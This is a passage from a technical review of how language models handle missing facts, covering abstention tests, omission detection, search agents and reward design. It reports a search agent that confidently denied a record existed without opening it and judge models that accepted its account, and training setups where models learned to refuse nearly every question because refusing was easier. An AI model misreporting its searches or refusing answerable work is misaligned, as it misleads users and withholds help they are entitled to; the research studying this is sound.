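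The test is somewhat unfair to the tuned models. Trust-Align was trained to abstain when the documents lack the answer, even if it could answer from memory, and Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents. The results show how these models perform when answers from memory are accepted, not how well they do the tasks they were trained for.

### Why abstaining is not the same as answering "unknown"

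"Unknown" is a conclusion that the evidence doesn't settle the question, while a model can abstain for any reason. Tests of abstention usually don't separate the two. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it expresses a lack of knowledge, adds caveats or points out what makes the question unanswerable. A model that correctly concluded that the documents leave the question open would get the same credit as one that was just unsure. The distinction can also change which questions count as answerable. *Abstain-R1* removes the option "I don't know" from a multiple-choice test because, with that option present, every question formally has an answer.

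A model that always abstains would get a perfect score on DeclineCraft's 300 unanswerable questions. But it would never answer "no" when the documents justify it, so its under-closure rate would be 100%. For example, it would abstain even if the manager supplied a complete register of fines and the supplier was not in it.

Adding answerable questions to a test exposes models that always abstain, but not every model that reasons badly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with versions that it should decline, so a model that always abstains scores zero. The best of 17 models got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. However, a model that reports every fact stated in its documents and abstains whenever a fact is missing could score perfectly on both stated and missing answers without ever considering whether a source was complete. To catch such a model, a test must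 include cases like those in CROWN-QA, where coverage is complete and a missing fact therefore means the answer is "no".

One reply is that users may not care why a model abstains, because abstaining is often less harmful than answering wrongly. Joren and colleagues note that a medical system may need strict accuracy while a creative one can answer more freely. Trust-Align 7B's results on DeclineCraft's 1,000 questions give this reply some support. The model gave roughly 234 fewer correct answers than the original model but also about 235 fewer wrong ones, including denials. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the tuned model is the better choice, at least when 30% of the questions are unanswerable.

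This is a good reason to prefer a cautious model for some purposes, but it does not show that the model can identify what its evidence covers. A cautious model may also abstain when it should answer, as when the builder's address is missing from the complete permit register and the correct answer is "no".

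## Why do models misread missing information?

When a model finds no mention of a fact in its passages, it also has to judge whether they leave out material that might mention it. Most errors in CROWN-QA began when models described a partial source as complete. Researchers have suggested that models may make such mistakes because they are poor at noticing gaps, prefer the word "no", mishandle negation, or have learned in training to give definite answers.

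### Missing lines are harder to find than added ones

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text. Each model received a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub.

A short program can find the deleted lines by comparing the two texts. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning, scored 71.2 out of 100 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 49.3. This score, called F1, is lower when a model misses deleted lines or lists lines that weren't deleted. When the researchers added lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

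The added lines came from Harry Potter, so they would have stood out in a poem. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used added lines that resembled the rest of the document, and tested the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models still found additions more easily than omissions. All three scored close to the maximum for lines added to code, but far below it for omissions. There appear to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026.

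Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw information from other positions in a text. A deleted line leaves no position to draw from. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted one:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 |
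| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 |

The markers helped every model, but they also made the task easier in a way unrelated to attention. A model that sees a marker only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the line after it. Even with markers, GPT-4.1-mini scored below 60 on all three kinds of document, so it had other difficulties.

Attention can also detect that a particular thing is absent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a model feature that becomes active when a certain word is present, unless "twitter" also appears and draws attention away from that word. The feature is therefore active only when "twitter" is missing. But detecting the absence of one specific word is much easier than finding whatever is missing from a document.

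### Omissions in clinical notes

Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A second model, called a judge, may then compare the note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a note omits something in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy omitted a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it added or altered one.

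Eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model, rated a faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. Two of the versions gave similar results with a Gemini model.

In practice, a judge sees a single note and has to decide whether to flag it:

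| Method | Flagged when a fact was missing | Flagged when the note was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything in the note supported? (yes or no) | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Is it supported, and is anything important missing? (yes or no) | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| The same two criteria, as an average of eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
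| List and check the facts in a single response | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking about omissions made the judge flag many more notes, including correct ones. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation didn't produce a usable detector either. The last two methods worked better because they replaced "is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions, such as whether the note mentions the patient's penicillin allergy. They still missed most omissions, and did badly when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared in another.

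Some of the gain in the last row may come from extra reasoning, because the single-response method had room to reason before answering and the judges in the first three rows did not. Without room to reason, the faulty note scored lower with the same prompt in only 55% of the omission pairs. Fox and colleagues also chose the flagging rules for the last two rows after the main run, which may make those results look somewhat better than they would be on new notes.

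This suggests that the purchasing manager would learn little by asking an assistant whether a register of fines "looks complete". The assistant may do better if asked whether the register has entries for each year since 2010. However, someone has to know which years to expect, and a year without entries may be a year without fines.

### A preference for the word "no"

The answer format may also lead models to say "no" too often. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes-or-no questions with versions of the same questions that offered two statements to choose between, one of them equivalent to "no".

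For each version, let Δ be the model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is negative, minus its accuracy on those whose right answer is positive. The negative-bias score is

NBS = ½ (Δ for yes-no questions − Δ for multiple choice)

Suppose a model gets 90% of the negative questions and 60% of the positive ones right in the yes-no version, but 80% of both in the multiple-choice version. Then Δ is 0.3 for the yes-no version and 0 for the multiple-choice version, and the score is 0.15. If the test has equal numbers of positive and negative questions, a score of 0.15 means the model gives the negative answer 15 percentage points more often in the yes-no version (65% of the time) than in the multiple-choice version (50%).

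Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models. They first asked each question in a way that let the model say it did not know, then sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or said it did not know. The bias was strongest in the last group. Supplying a relevant passage or offering the option "I don't know" generally reduced the bias, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

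This resembles the inference that people make when they assume they would have heard of something if it were true. But a model that had inferred from its own ignorance that a statement was false should choose the negative answer in both versions. The difference between them suggests that the models partly just favour the word "no". (The multiple-choice options also spell out the two statements in full, which may help for other reasons.)

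A preference for "no" could contribute to over-closure when a user asks a yes-no question and the passages don't settle it. But it can't be the main cause of the errors in CROWN-QA, because Gemma often over-closed even with the certificate prompts, in which software chose the final label. It also wouldn't explain why models in ClosureBench answered "unknown" when the record was complete.

### Explicit "not" is a different problem

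A model has to process a negation if an audit states that no regulator has fined the supplier, but not if the audit never mentions fines. It could handle one of these cases well and the other badly.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied explicit negation in six open models. They wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". They checked whether each model gave the right ending a higher probability than the ending that fit the other sentence in the pair.

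The models were right for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right ending in at least 95% of pairs, but often by too little to change the models' preferred answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to the models' later layers, where attention promoted words associated with the negated one, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When they prevented those layers from drawing on most of the earlier text, accuracy on negated sentences rose in every model, including from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These are the best results from trying the change at different layers, so they show that the later layers interfere but may overstate how well the change would work on new sentences.

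The correct processing of negation was also examined in two of the models. These models combine "not" with the word it negates to form a new concept, so "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". To a lesser extent, they also suppress the negated word itself.

An error of this kind could make a model misread an explicit denial of a fine as evidence of one, or misapply a rule such as "do not answer 'no' if the source is partial". But it doesn't explain why a model would read passages that never mention fines and conclude that there was no fine.

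### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because their training and evaluation favour guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, by checking whether its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

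share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share that the test misclassifies

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This holds if the model's probabilities are well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the text it learned to imitate.

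Later training may also teach models to guess if developers use it to improve scores on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises a model's average score when the search finds nothing.

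The incentive to guess could be especially strong for yes-no questions. A guessed birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but if few suppliers have been fined, "no" will usually be the right answer to whether a particular supplier has been, whatever the files contain. A test that compares answers only with the facts would then reward over-closure, unlike one that counts "unknown" as the right answer when the evidence is incomplete.

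One objection is that a test does not train a model by itself. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the paper, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but maintains that they set the wrong incentives. The argument therefore depends on how far developers train their models to do well on these tests, which the paper does not measure. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

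Overconfidence may also have other sources. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading but adds that training on human feedback can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that models lack a way to estimate what information they lack. If these causes matter more than grading, changing how tests award points would reduce overconfidence less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

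The theory also fits only some of the errors models make when facts are missing. It could explain an incorrect "no", but several models answered "unknown" on ClosureBench questions where the benchmark counted "false" as correct. The theory also doesn't distinguish abstaining from correctly answering "unknown".

### Which causes have researchers tested?

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed the suspected cause and errors decreased. Song and colleagues changed the answer format, and Zhou and colleagues changed attention in the later layers. Fox and colleagues showed that replacing an open-ended question with specific ones helps judges find omissions, although the single-response version also had more room to reason. These experiments establish causes of errors in their own tasks, but none measured false "no" answers from retrieved passages.

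Fu and colleagues' explanation of why models miss omissions is less certain because their markers changed two things at once, giving the model something to attend to and showing it where to look. The grading argument fits models' tendency to guess, but Kalai and colleagues did not test whether grading rules cause it by training otherwise identical models under different rules. Training methods such as Trust-Align can make a model abstain more, but that is not evidence that grading made the original model guess.

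No one appears to have directly tested why small models treat a "highlights digest" as complete. The models may have learned from human writing to read lists as exhaustive, as people often do in conversation. Researchers could test this by presenting the same titles from a digest either as a list or scattered through a paragraph. If models wrongly answered "no" much more often when given the list, the list format would be part of the cause.

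## When may a search agent say that something does not exist?

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the evidence and the model only had to judge what that evidence covered. Even in ClosureBench's two-source test, the prompt supplied both sources. A search agent writes its own queries, opens documents and decides when to stop, so what its evidence covers depends on where it looked. An empty result shows only that the query found nothing in the index it searched.

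A failed search may provide no evidence that something is absent, as an example in *Knowing When to Yield* shows. A simulated user tells a household agent that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The agent goes to look, because looking carries a smaller penalty than guessing or asking the user. The cabinet is closed, which is no evidence about its contents. The agent rejects the claim only after opening the cabinet and receiving a complete list of what's inside, a glass bottle and a plate. Many failed searches in a company are just as uninformative as finding the cabinet closed. A time-out or a refused login returns no documents, and if the software passes this on as an empty list, the model can't tell that the search failed.

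No agent can search the whole web. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise that invented concepts do not exist. The researchers noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain when asked about these concepts, probably because the search finds no matches. But the researchers chose the concepts by a similar inference, counting a concept as non-existent if it did not appear in a large web collection. They acknowledge that the collection may omit real concepts and that it ends in 2023, so it can't include terms coined later.

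*From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems, including commercial research agents, on four skills, one of which was rejecting false premises. The best system averaged only 19.9% across all four, although some systems did comparatively well at detecting false premises.

### Did the agent look before it answered?

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether an agent checks the right places before it denies that a record exists. The test uses a simulated company with 72 people, nine record systems and a log of 22,530 events over 60 days. Flynt specified which events should follow which others, such as a written review after a serious customer complaint. If the log contains the complaint but no review, the software records the absence and lists the places an agent must check to establish it.

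Of the 96 questions in the test, 39 are "Silence" questions of this kind, some about records that exist and some about records that don't. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%. An agent that answers "no" after searching only one system therefore scores poorly even if the answer is correct.

One question was whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie in the company's Confluence wiki on 2 March 2026 and, if not, which step in the process was missed. The page existed and was one of eleven documents on the list to check. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replied that there was no such page and that a colleague had created the relevant one. It cited a video meeting and a different wiki page but had never opened the page in question. It scored 0 for the answer, 0.273 for the search and 0.191 overall.

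Flynt then asked two other models to grade the agent's answer. Kimi-K2.6 gave it 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 even credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date". Neither model received a record of the searches, so both had only the agent's own account. A judge with that record and the list of required documents might have caught the error, but Flynt argues for using a simple program because it can catch the error with the same information.

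Across the 39 questions, the agent's answer score was 0.359 with search and 0.487 without any access to the company's records. If each answer was scored as right or wrong, the agent got 14 correct with search and 19 without, which is about what guessing would give. Perhaps a shallow search gave the agent a reason to say "no" when it would otherwise have guessed. But a difference of five questions could easily be due to chance, and Flynt doesn't report how many errors were false denials.

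The study is also small. Its one author built the simulated company and tested one agent. An agent that found good evidence in a place not on the list would lose marks for its search. The Confluence case is still a clear example of a confident false "no" that two strong models accepted, but the scores are a poor guide to how often this happens.

### What do repeated searches add?

Suppose the files contain a notice of a fine, and each search has a 70% chance of finding it (a recall of 0.7). If three searches are independent, the probability that they all miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. But if all three queries are rewordings that depend on the word "fine", they will all miss a notice that uses "penalty" instead, so the probability of missing the fine stays close to 0.3.

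Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose 20% of the recorded fines are in scanned pages without searchable text, where no query can find them, and each search finds any other fine with probability 0.875. One search still has a recall of 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. Three searches, independent apart from the scans, all miss with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

and a hundred searches would still miss one fine in five. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for silence, assuming that half of all suppliers have had a fine and that the files mention 90% of fines:

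| Searches that find nothing | Chance of missing a recorded fine | Probability that there was a fine |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 27% |
| Three that fail for the same reason | 30% | 27% |
| Three that share a blind spot for 20% of fines | 20% | 22% |
| Three independent ones | 2.7% | 11% |
| A perfect search | 0% | 9% |

Real follow-up searches seem to be far from independent. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, check claims against all of Wikipedia. For 128 claims, they knew which sentences settled the matter. A single search found all the necessary sentences for 109 of these claims and missed some for the other 19. We would expect an independent second search with the same success rate to succeed for about 16 of the 19.

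In one method, the model wrote up to three questions about each claim, searched for an answer to each, and could then search again for any still unanswered. This completed the evidence for only 5 of the 19 claims and lost some evidence for two others. The model that gives the verdict reads at most eight passages, so new ones can displace old ones. In another method, the model asked for another search only if the evidence seemed insufficient, which completed the evidence for one claim.

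An agent that chose its own search tools did worse still, delivering complete evidence for 85 of the 128 claims. Of its 293 investigations, which included claims from a third collection, 71 ended because it repeated an action it had already taken. A stronger model might search more inventively, but the number of searches is a poor measure of thoroughness. For the supplier, a search under the parent company's name or in a regulator's register would add more than another rewording of the same query.

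### Searches that can fail clearly

A similarity search returns the nearest passages whether or not they are relevant, so it almost always returns something. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* that reworded queries tend to return many of the same passages because their meanings are similar. In their system, LogicalRAG, the model instead writes explicit conditions using AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases. To look for a fine, the model could require the supplier's name AND (fine OR penalty OR sanction). The system finds the passages that meet the conditions, then ranks them.

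An empty result now means exactly that no indexed passage contains the supplier's name together with any of those three words. By the containment rule of Min and colleagues, the agent can then answer "no" if asked whether the index contains such a passage, but not if asked whether a regulator fined the supplier. For example, the supplier's name might be at the end of one passage and the penalty at the start of the next.

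Zeng and colleagues removed the passages needed to answer 400 questions from each of three collections. They compared LogicalRAG with an agent that used the same procedure but searched by similarity and keywords combined:

| Response when the evidence was missing | Combined search | LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Gave the right answer anyway | 10.5% | 9.0% |

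They attribute the improvement to the clearer signal from a search that fails under explicit conditions. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. When the evidence was available, LogicalRAG was about as accurate as the combined search on all of Wikipedia (71.7% versus 71.6%) but slightly less accurate on smaller collections (78.4% versus 80.7%). Some of the extra refusals may therefore occur because its search finds less. They also did not ask the agents to conclude that something doesn't exist.

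### A certificate for something that did not happen

If the files are small enough, an agent can read all of them instead of searching. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to logs of AI agents that work together. Suppose a purchasing agent learns that its approval for an order has been revoked, and it must cancel the order by a deadline. If the log contains no cancellation, the agent may have failed to cancel, or the log may not have recorded cancellations.

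Their system, CAVERT, has a language model review the log one page at a time for a valid cancellation. Finding none on a page is a result about that page only. To certify that there was no cancellation at all, the software checks that:

- the reviews cover every event in the log
- every page has a completed review that found no cancellation
- the log contains the event that marks the deadline

If any check fails, the cancellation remains "unknown". In a worked example with a one-page log, changing the number of completed reviews from one to zero changes the verdict from "violation" to "undetermined". Even a complete set of reviews is not enough for a "violation", because the log itself may be incomplete. CAVERT therefore requires separate evidence that the relevant channels were recording until the deadline.

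The certificate lets readers check whether the model reviewed each page, but not whether it read the page correctly. It also applies only to the step from "no cancellation found" to "no cancellation", so the model can still draw hasty conclusions at other steps. When Yu and colleagues deleted confirmations and other records from a set of logs, CAVERT answered "no violation" in 25 of the 76 cases that the remaining evidence could not settle.

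### When a list counts as complete

Reading everything is impossible in a collection of 553 million documents, the size that Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, used to test search agents. Some of their 423 questions ask for every member of a set, so they had to decide when a reference list was complete. They accepted three grounds:

- A document gives the full list or states how many members it has.
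- The candidates form a fixed group, and someone has checked each one.
- A recorded search has found no further members and left no plausible candidate unresolved.

They describe the last of these as a best-effort judgement rather than a proof. To reach it, an agent searches for documents that contain lists, for known candidates by name, and for descriptions of the category, and examines the top 50 results of each query. Another agent then looks for members the first one missed, and one of the researchers reviews the findings.

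Under their rules, failing to find evidence about a candidate justifies neither including nor excluding it. To exclude a candidate, the agent needs a fact that shows which condition the candidate fails. Suppose the manager asks which of the company's 40 suppliers have ever been fined. The group is fixed, so the agent can check them one by one. If it finds fines for six, good evidence against a fine for 33, and nothing either way for the last, it cannot yet say that the list of six is complete. Exclusion is therefore a large part of the work, accounting for about 35% of the reasoning steps in the questions about sets and totals.

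A correct list does not show that the agent searched thoroughly. More than half of the 71 questions from the DeepSearchQA collection ask for sets. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.1% of these 71 questions exactly right, but its searches returned supporting documents for only 75.7% of the reasoning steps on average. It could answer 70.4% of the questions without searching, so its memory probably filled many of the gaps. A manager who needs to know whether a list of fined suppliers is complete could not rely on the model's memory.

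### What a negative report should contain

An agent that reports "I found no fines" may have run one query or read every register in full. To let the reader judge, it should report where it searched, for what period, with which terms, and what it knows it could not check, including anything missed because of a time-out or refused login. The software should fill in these fields from its search log, because the model's own description of what it did may be wrong. It also helps to run the same search for a fine that is known to be in the files. If the search misses that fine, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

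For the supplier, the report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Places searched | All 412 entries in the environment agency's complete register of fines; keyword search of the company's contracts and audits |
| Period | Fines from 1 January 2010 to 30 November 2026 |
| Terms | The supplier's current name, two former names and its parent company; for the company's files, each name with "fine", "penalty" or "sanction" |
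| Known gaps | No access to the tax office's register; 14 scanned audits without searchable text |

With this report, the agent can answer "no" when asked whether the environment agency fined the supplier under any of those names in that period. Whether any regulator has ever fined the supplier remains "unknown". The manager can see that the next steps are to request the tax office's register and have someone read the 14 audits.

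## How can models be trained or prompted to handle missing facts correctly?

A search log can show a model where an agent looked, but the model still has to draw the right conclusion from it. Reinforcement learning is one way to improve those conclusions. The model answers many questions, software gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. What the model learns about missing facts depends on what the reward measures.

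### Scoring by the facts or by the evidence

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions from partial documents that don't mention the fact in question, and 90% of these facts are false. A reply earns +1 if it is true of the world and −1 if it is false, while "unknown" earns 0. A model that always says "no" then earns on average

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The justified answer, "unknown", earns 0, so this reward teaches over-closure.

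If P is the probability that a fact is true even though the documents don't mention it, the average reward for "no" is 1 − 2P, which is above 0 whenever P is below 50%. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the same threshold for answers of any kind. With these rewards, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining once the model is right more than half the time. A heavier penalty for wrong answers makes the model more cautious, but the penalty needed depends on how often the facts are true. In the example, it would have to exceed 9 before "unknown" had the higher average reward, and if only 2% of the facts were true, it would have to exceed 49.

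The alternative is to score each reply by what the evidence justifies. The table compares average rewards when the documents don't mention the fact:

| Coverage | Reply | Scored by the facts | Scored by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | no | 0.8 | −1 |
| Partial | unknown | 0 | +1 |
| Complete | no | +1 | +1 |
| Complete | unknown | 0 | −1 |

If a model's replies are scored against the facts, "no" is the better reply whether the documents' coverage is complete or partial, so the model has no reason to check coverage. Scoring replies against the evidence makes the better reply depend on coverage, regardless of how many of the claims are false.

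The mix of training examples still matters. If nine in ten examples with a missing fact have partial evidence, a model that always says "unknown" earns 0.8, so the original problem returns with "unknown" in place of "no". With equal numbers of complete and partial examples, always saying "no" and always saying "unknown" both earn 0.

### Why a flat bonus for abstaining can backfire

A simpler idea is to give the model a fixed reward whenever it abstains. Suppose that reward is 0.3, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one scores −1. A model that reads complete registers correctly 60% of the time averages 0.2 by answering and 0.3 by abstaining. It therefore learns to say "unknown" about registers that justify "no", which is under-closure. Once it stops answering, it also gets no more training in reading them.

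Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried several values of the bonus on multiple-choice medical questions. They added "I don't know" to the options and trained two small models with +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite 2B: right / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% / 0% | 60.6% / 0% |
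| −0.25 | 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% / 78% | 55.7% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 41% |

Before training, Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly, which is below the 50% threshold, so it makes sense that it mostly stopped answering when abstaining earned 0. Qwen3 started at 67.5% and kept answering more often. The same reward for abstaining can therefore suit one model but make another abstain too much. The test had only about 100 questions and provided no documents, but every question had a correct answer among its options.

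An even smaller bonus for abstaining can make a model refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. When they added a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model refused 99.9% of questions. Answering would have earned a higher average reward on any question the model got right more than 5% of the time. They suggest that the model learned to refuse because refusing is far easier than searching in several steps.

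The training method probably made this worse. It scores each attempt at a question by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that question and dividing by the standard deviation. If seven attempts are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal scores about 2.6 whether its reward was 0.05 or 1. On questions the model cannot yet answer, a small bonus for refusing therefore has the same effect as a large one.

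### Rewarding a judgement about the evidence

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model for judging whether its passages contained enough to answer the question. They took between 2,000 and 2,600 training questions from each of two datasets: QASPER, which asks about research papers, and HotpotQA, which requires combining Wikipedia articles. They included the passages with the answer in half of the examples and replaced them with similar passages in the rest. They used several search methods to find passages, so that some misleading passages would be harder to recognise than others.

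The reward comes in stages, and scoring stops at the first failure:

1. A reply in the required format earns 0.5.
2. Correctly marking the evidence as sufficient or insufficient earns another 1.
3. If the evidence is sufficient, the model earns more the closer its quotation and answer are to the reference versions.

A model that marks the evidence as insufficient may still offer an answer from memory, but this earns nothing extra. The table shows how often each model answered correctly when it could and gave a warning or refusal when it couldn't:

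| Model and training | QASPER: answerable / unanswerable | HotpotQA: answerable / unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 78.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating example answers | 62.3% / 67.3% | 84.1% / 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 36.8% / 61.0% | 11.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% / 74.9% | 91.6% / 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 70.6% / 30.7% | 27.4% / 89.2% |
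| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1% / 74.5% | 88.9% / 44.6% |

GRACE gave Qwen the best balance on both datasets and avoided the large loss of correct answers that Trust-Align caused here, as it did on DeclineCraft. Llama's results were mixed. On HotpotQA, training more than tripled its correct answers but halved its correct refusals. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

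GRACE's training data have only two labels, "sufficient" and "insufficient", and no category for justified negatives. Examples with the answer passages removed are always labeled "insufficient". A model could learn from this that a missing fact always means insufficient evidence, which is wrong when the source is a complete register. The third stage also requires a quotation, but no sentence in a register states that the supplier is absent from it. To reward a justified "no", the reference quotation would have to be the statement that the register is complete.

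*Abstain-R1* adds a reward for explaining what is missing. The researchers first had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model imitate 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. In one unanswerable problem, the model must find x² + y, but the text never defines y. The model gets 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. On answerable problems, it gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

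| Model | Right on answerable questions | Needless "I don't know" | Correct "I don't know" | Also explained what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Full training without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

Removing the penalty for answering "unknown" when the answer is available nearly doubled needless abstention, so the reward needs that penalty. These data have no category for justified negatives either, but the reward for a good explanation could still be used with documents. For example, a model would get the full reward for replying that the main-track index does not cover workshop papers, and less for replying only "unknown".

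### Rewarding abstention on hard questions

Other methods pay more for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. In AWA-RL, the method that Zhang, Fan and colleagues propose in place of a flat bonus, a version of the model that never abstains first attempts each training question several times. If its success rate is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 0.05. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. During training, the software lowers these rewards if the model refuses more often than expected and raises them if it refuses less often.

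They trained on 5,000 questions, after the model had imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger one. Averaged over three collections of questions that require several steps, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Refused | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL was more accurate than the fixed bonus on both measures, although 0.2 was the best of six courage settings on these same tests. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data without a special reward was unreliable. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused 1.8% of test questions if it had first imitated the stronger model and 52.2% if it had not.

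Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, estimate difficulty during training instead. The model answers each question several times from five Wikipedia passages. If one answer is right and four are wrong, abstaining on that question earns about 0.39, and if four are right and one is wrong, it costs 0.39. Confidence also affects the reward for answering, which is

+1 or −1, minus ½(c − y)²

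where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore earns about −1.4 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%.

They compared CalibraRL with TruthRL, an earlier method with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Averaged over three collections of questions, it raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were right from 64.6% to 68.7%. It also raised "truthfulness" from 79.7% to 85.8%, but this measure counts every abstention as a success, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. For one of the collections, Natural Questions, the published scores imply these results:

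| Training of Llama 3 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| 1 for right answers, 0 otherwise | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

CalibraRL gave about 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers than TruthRL, but also about 7 points fewer right ones. As with Trust-Align, this greater caution does not show that the model understands its evidence better. With Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL also improved the average balance between right and wrong answers.

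Neither AWA-RL nor CalibraRL labels justified negatives in its training data. Both reward abstention according to how often the model matches the reference answer, which is not a reliable measure of coverage. If a complete register is long and hard to read, the model will often fail to match the reference answer, and the reward will encourage it to say "unknown" when it should learn to read the register.

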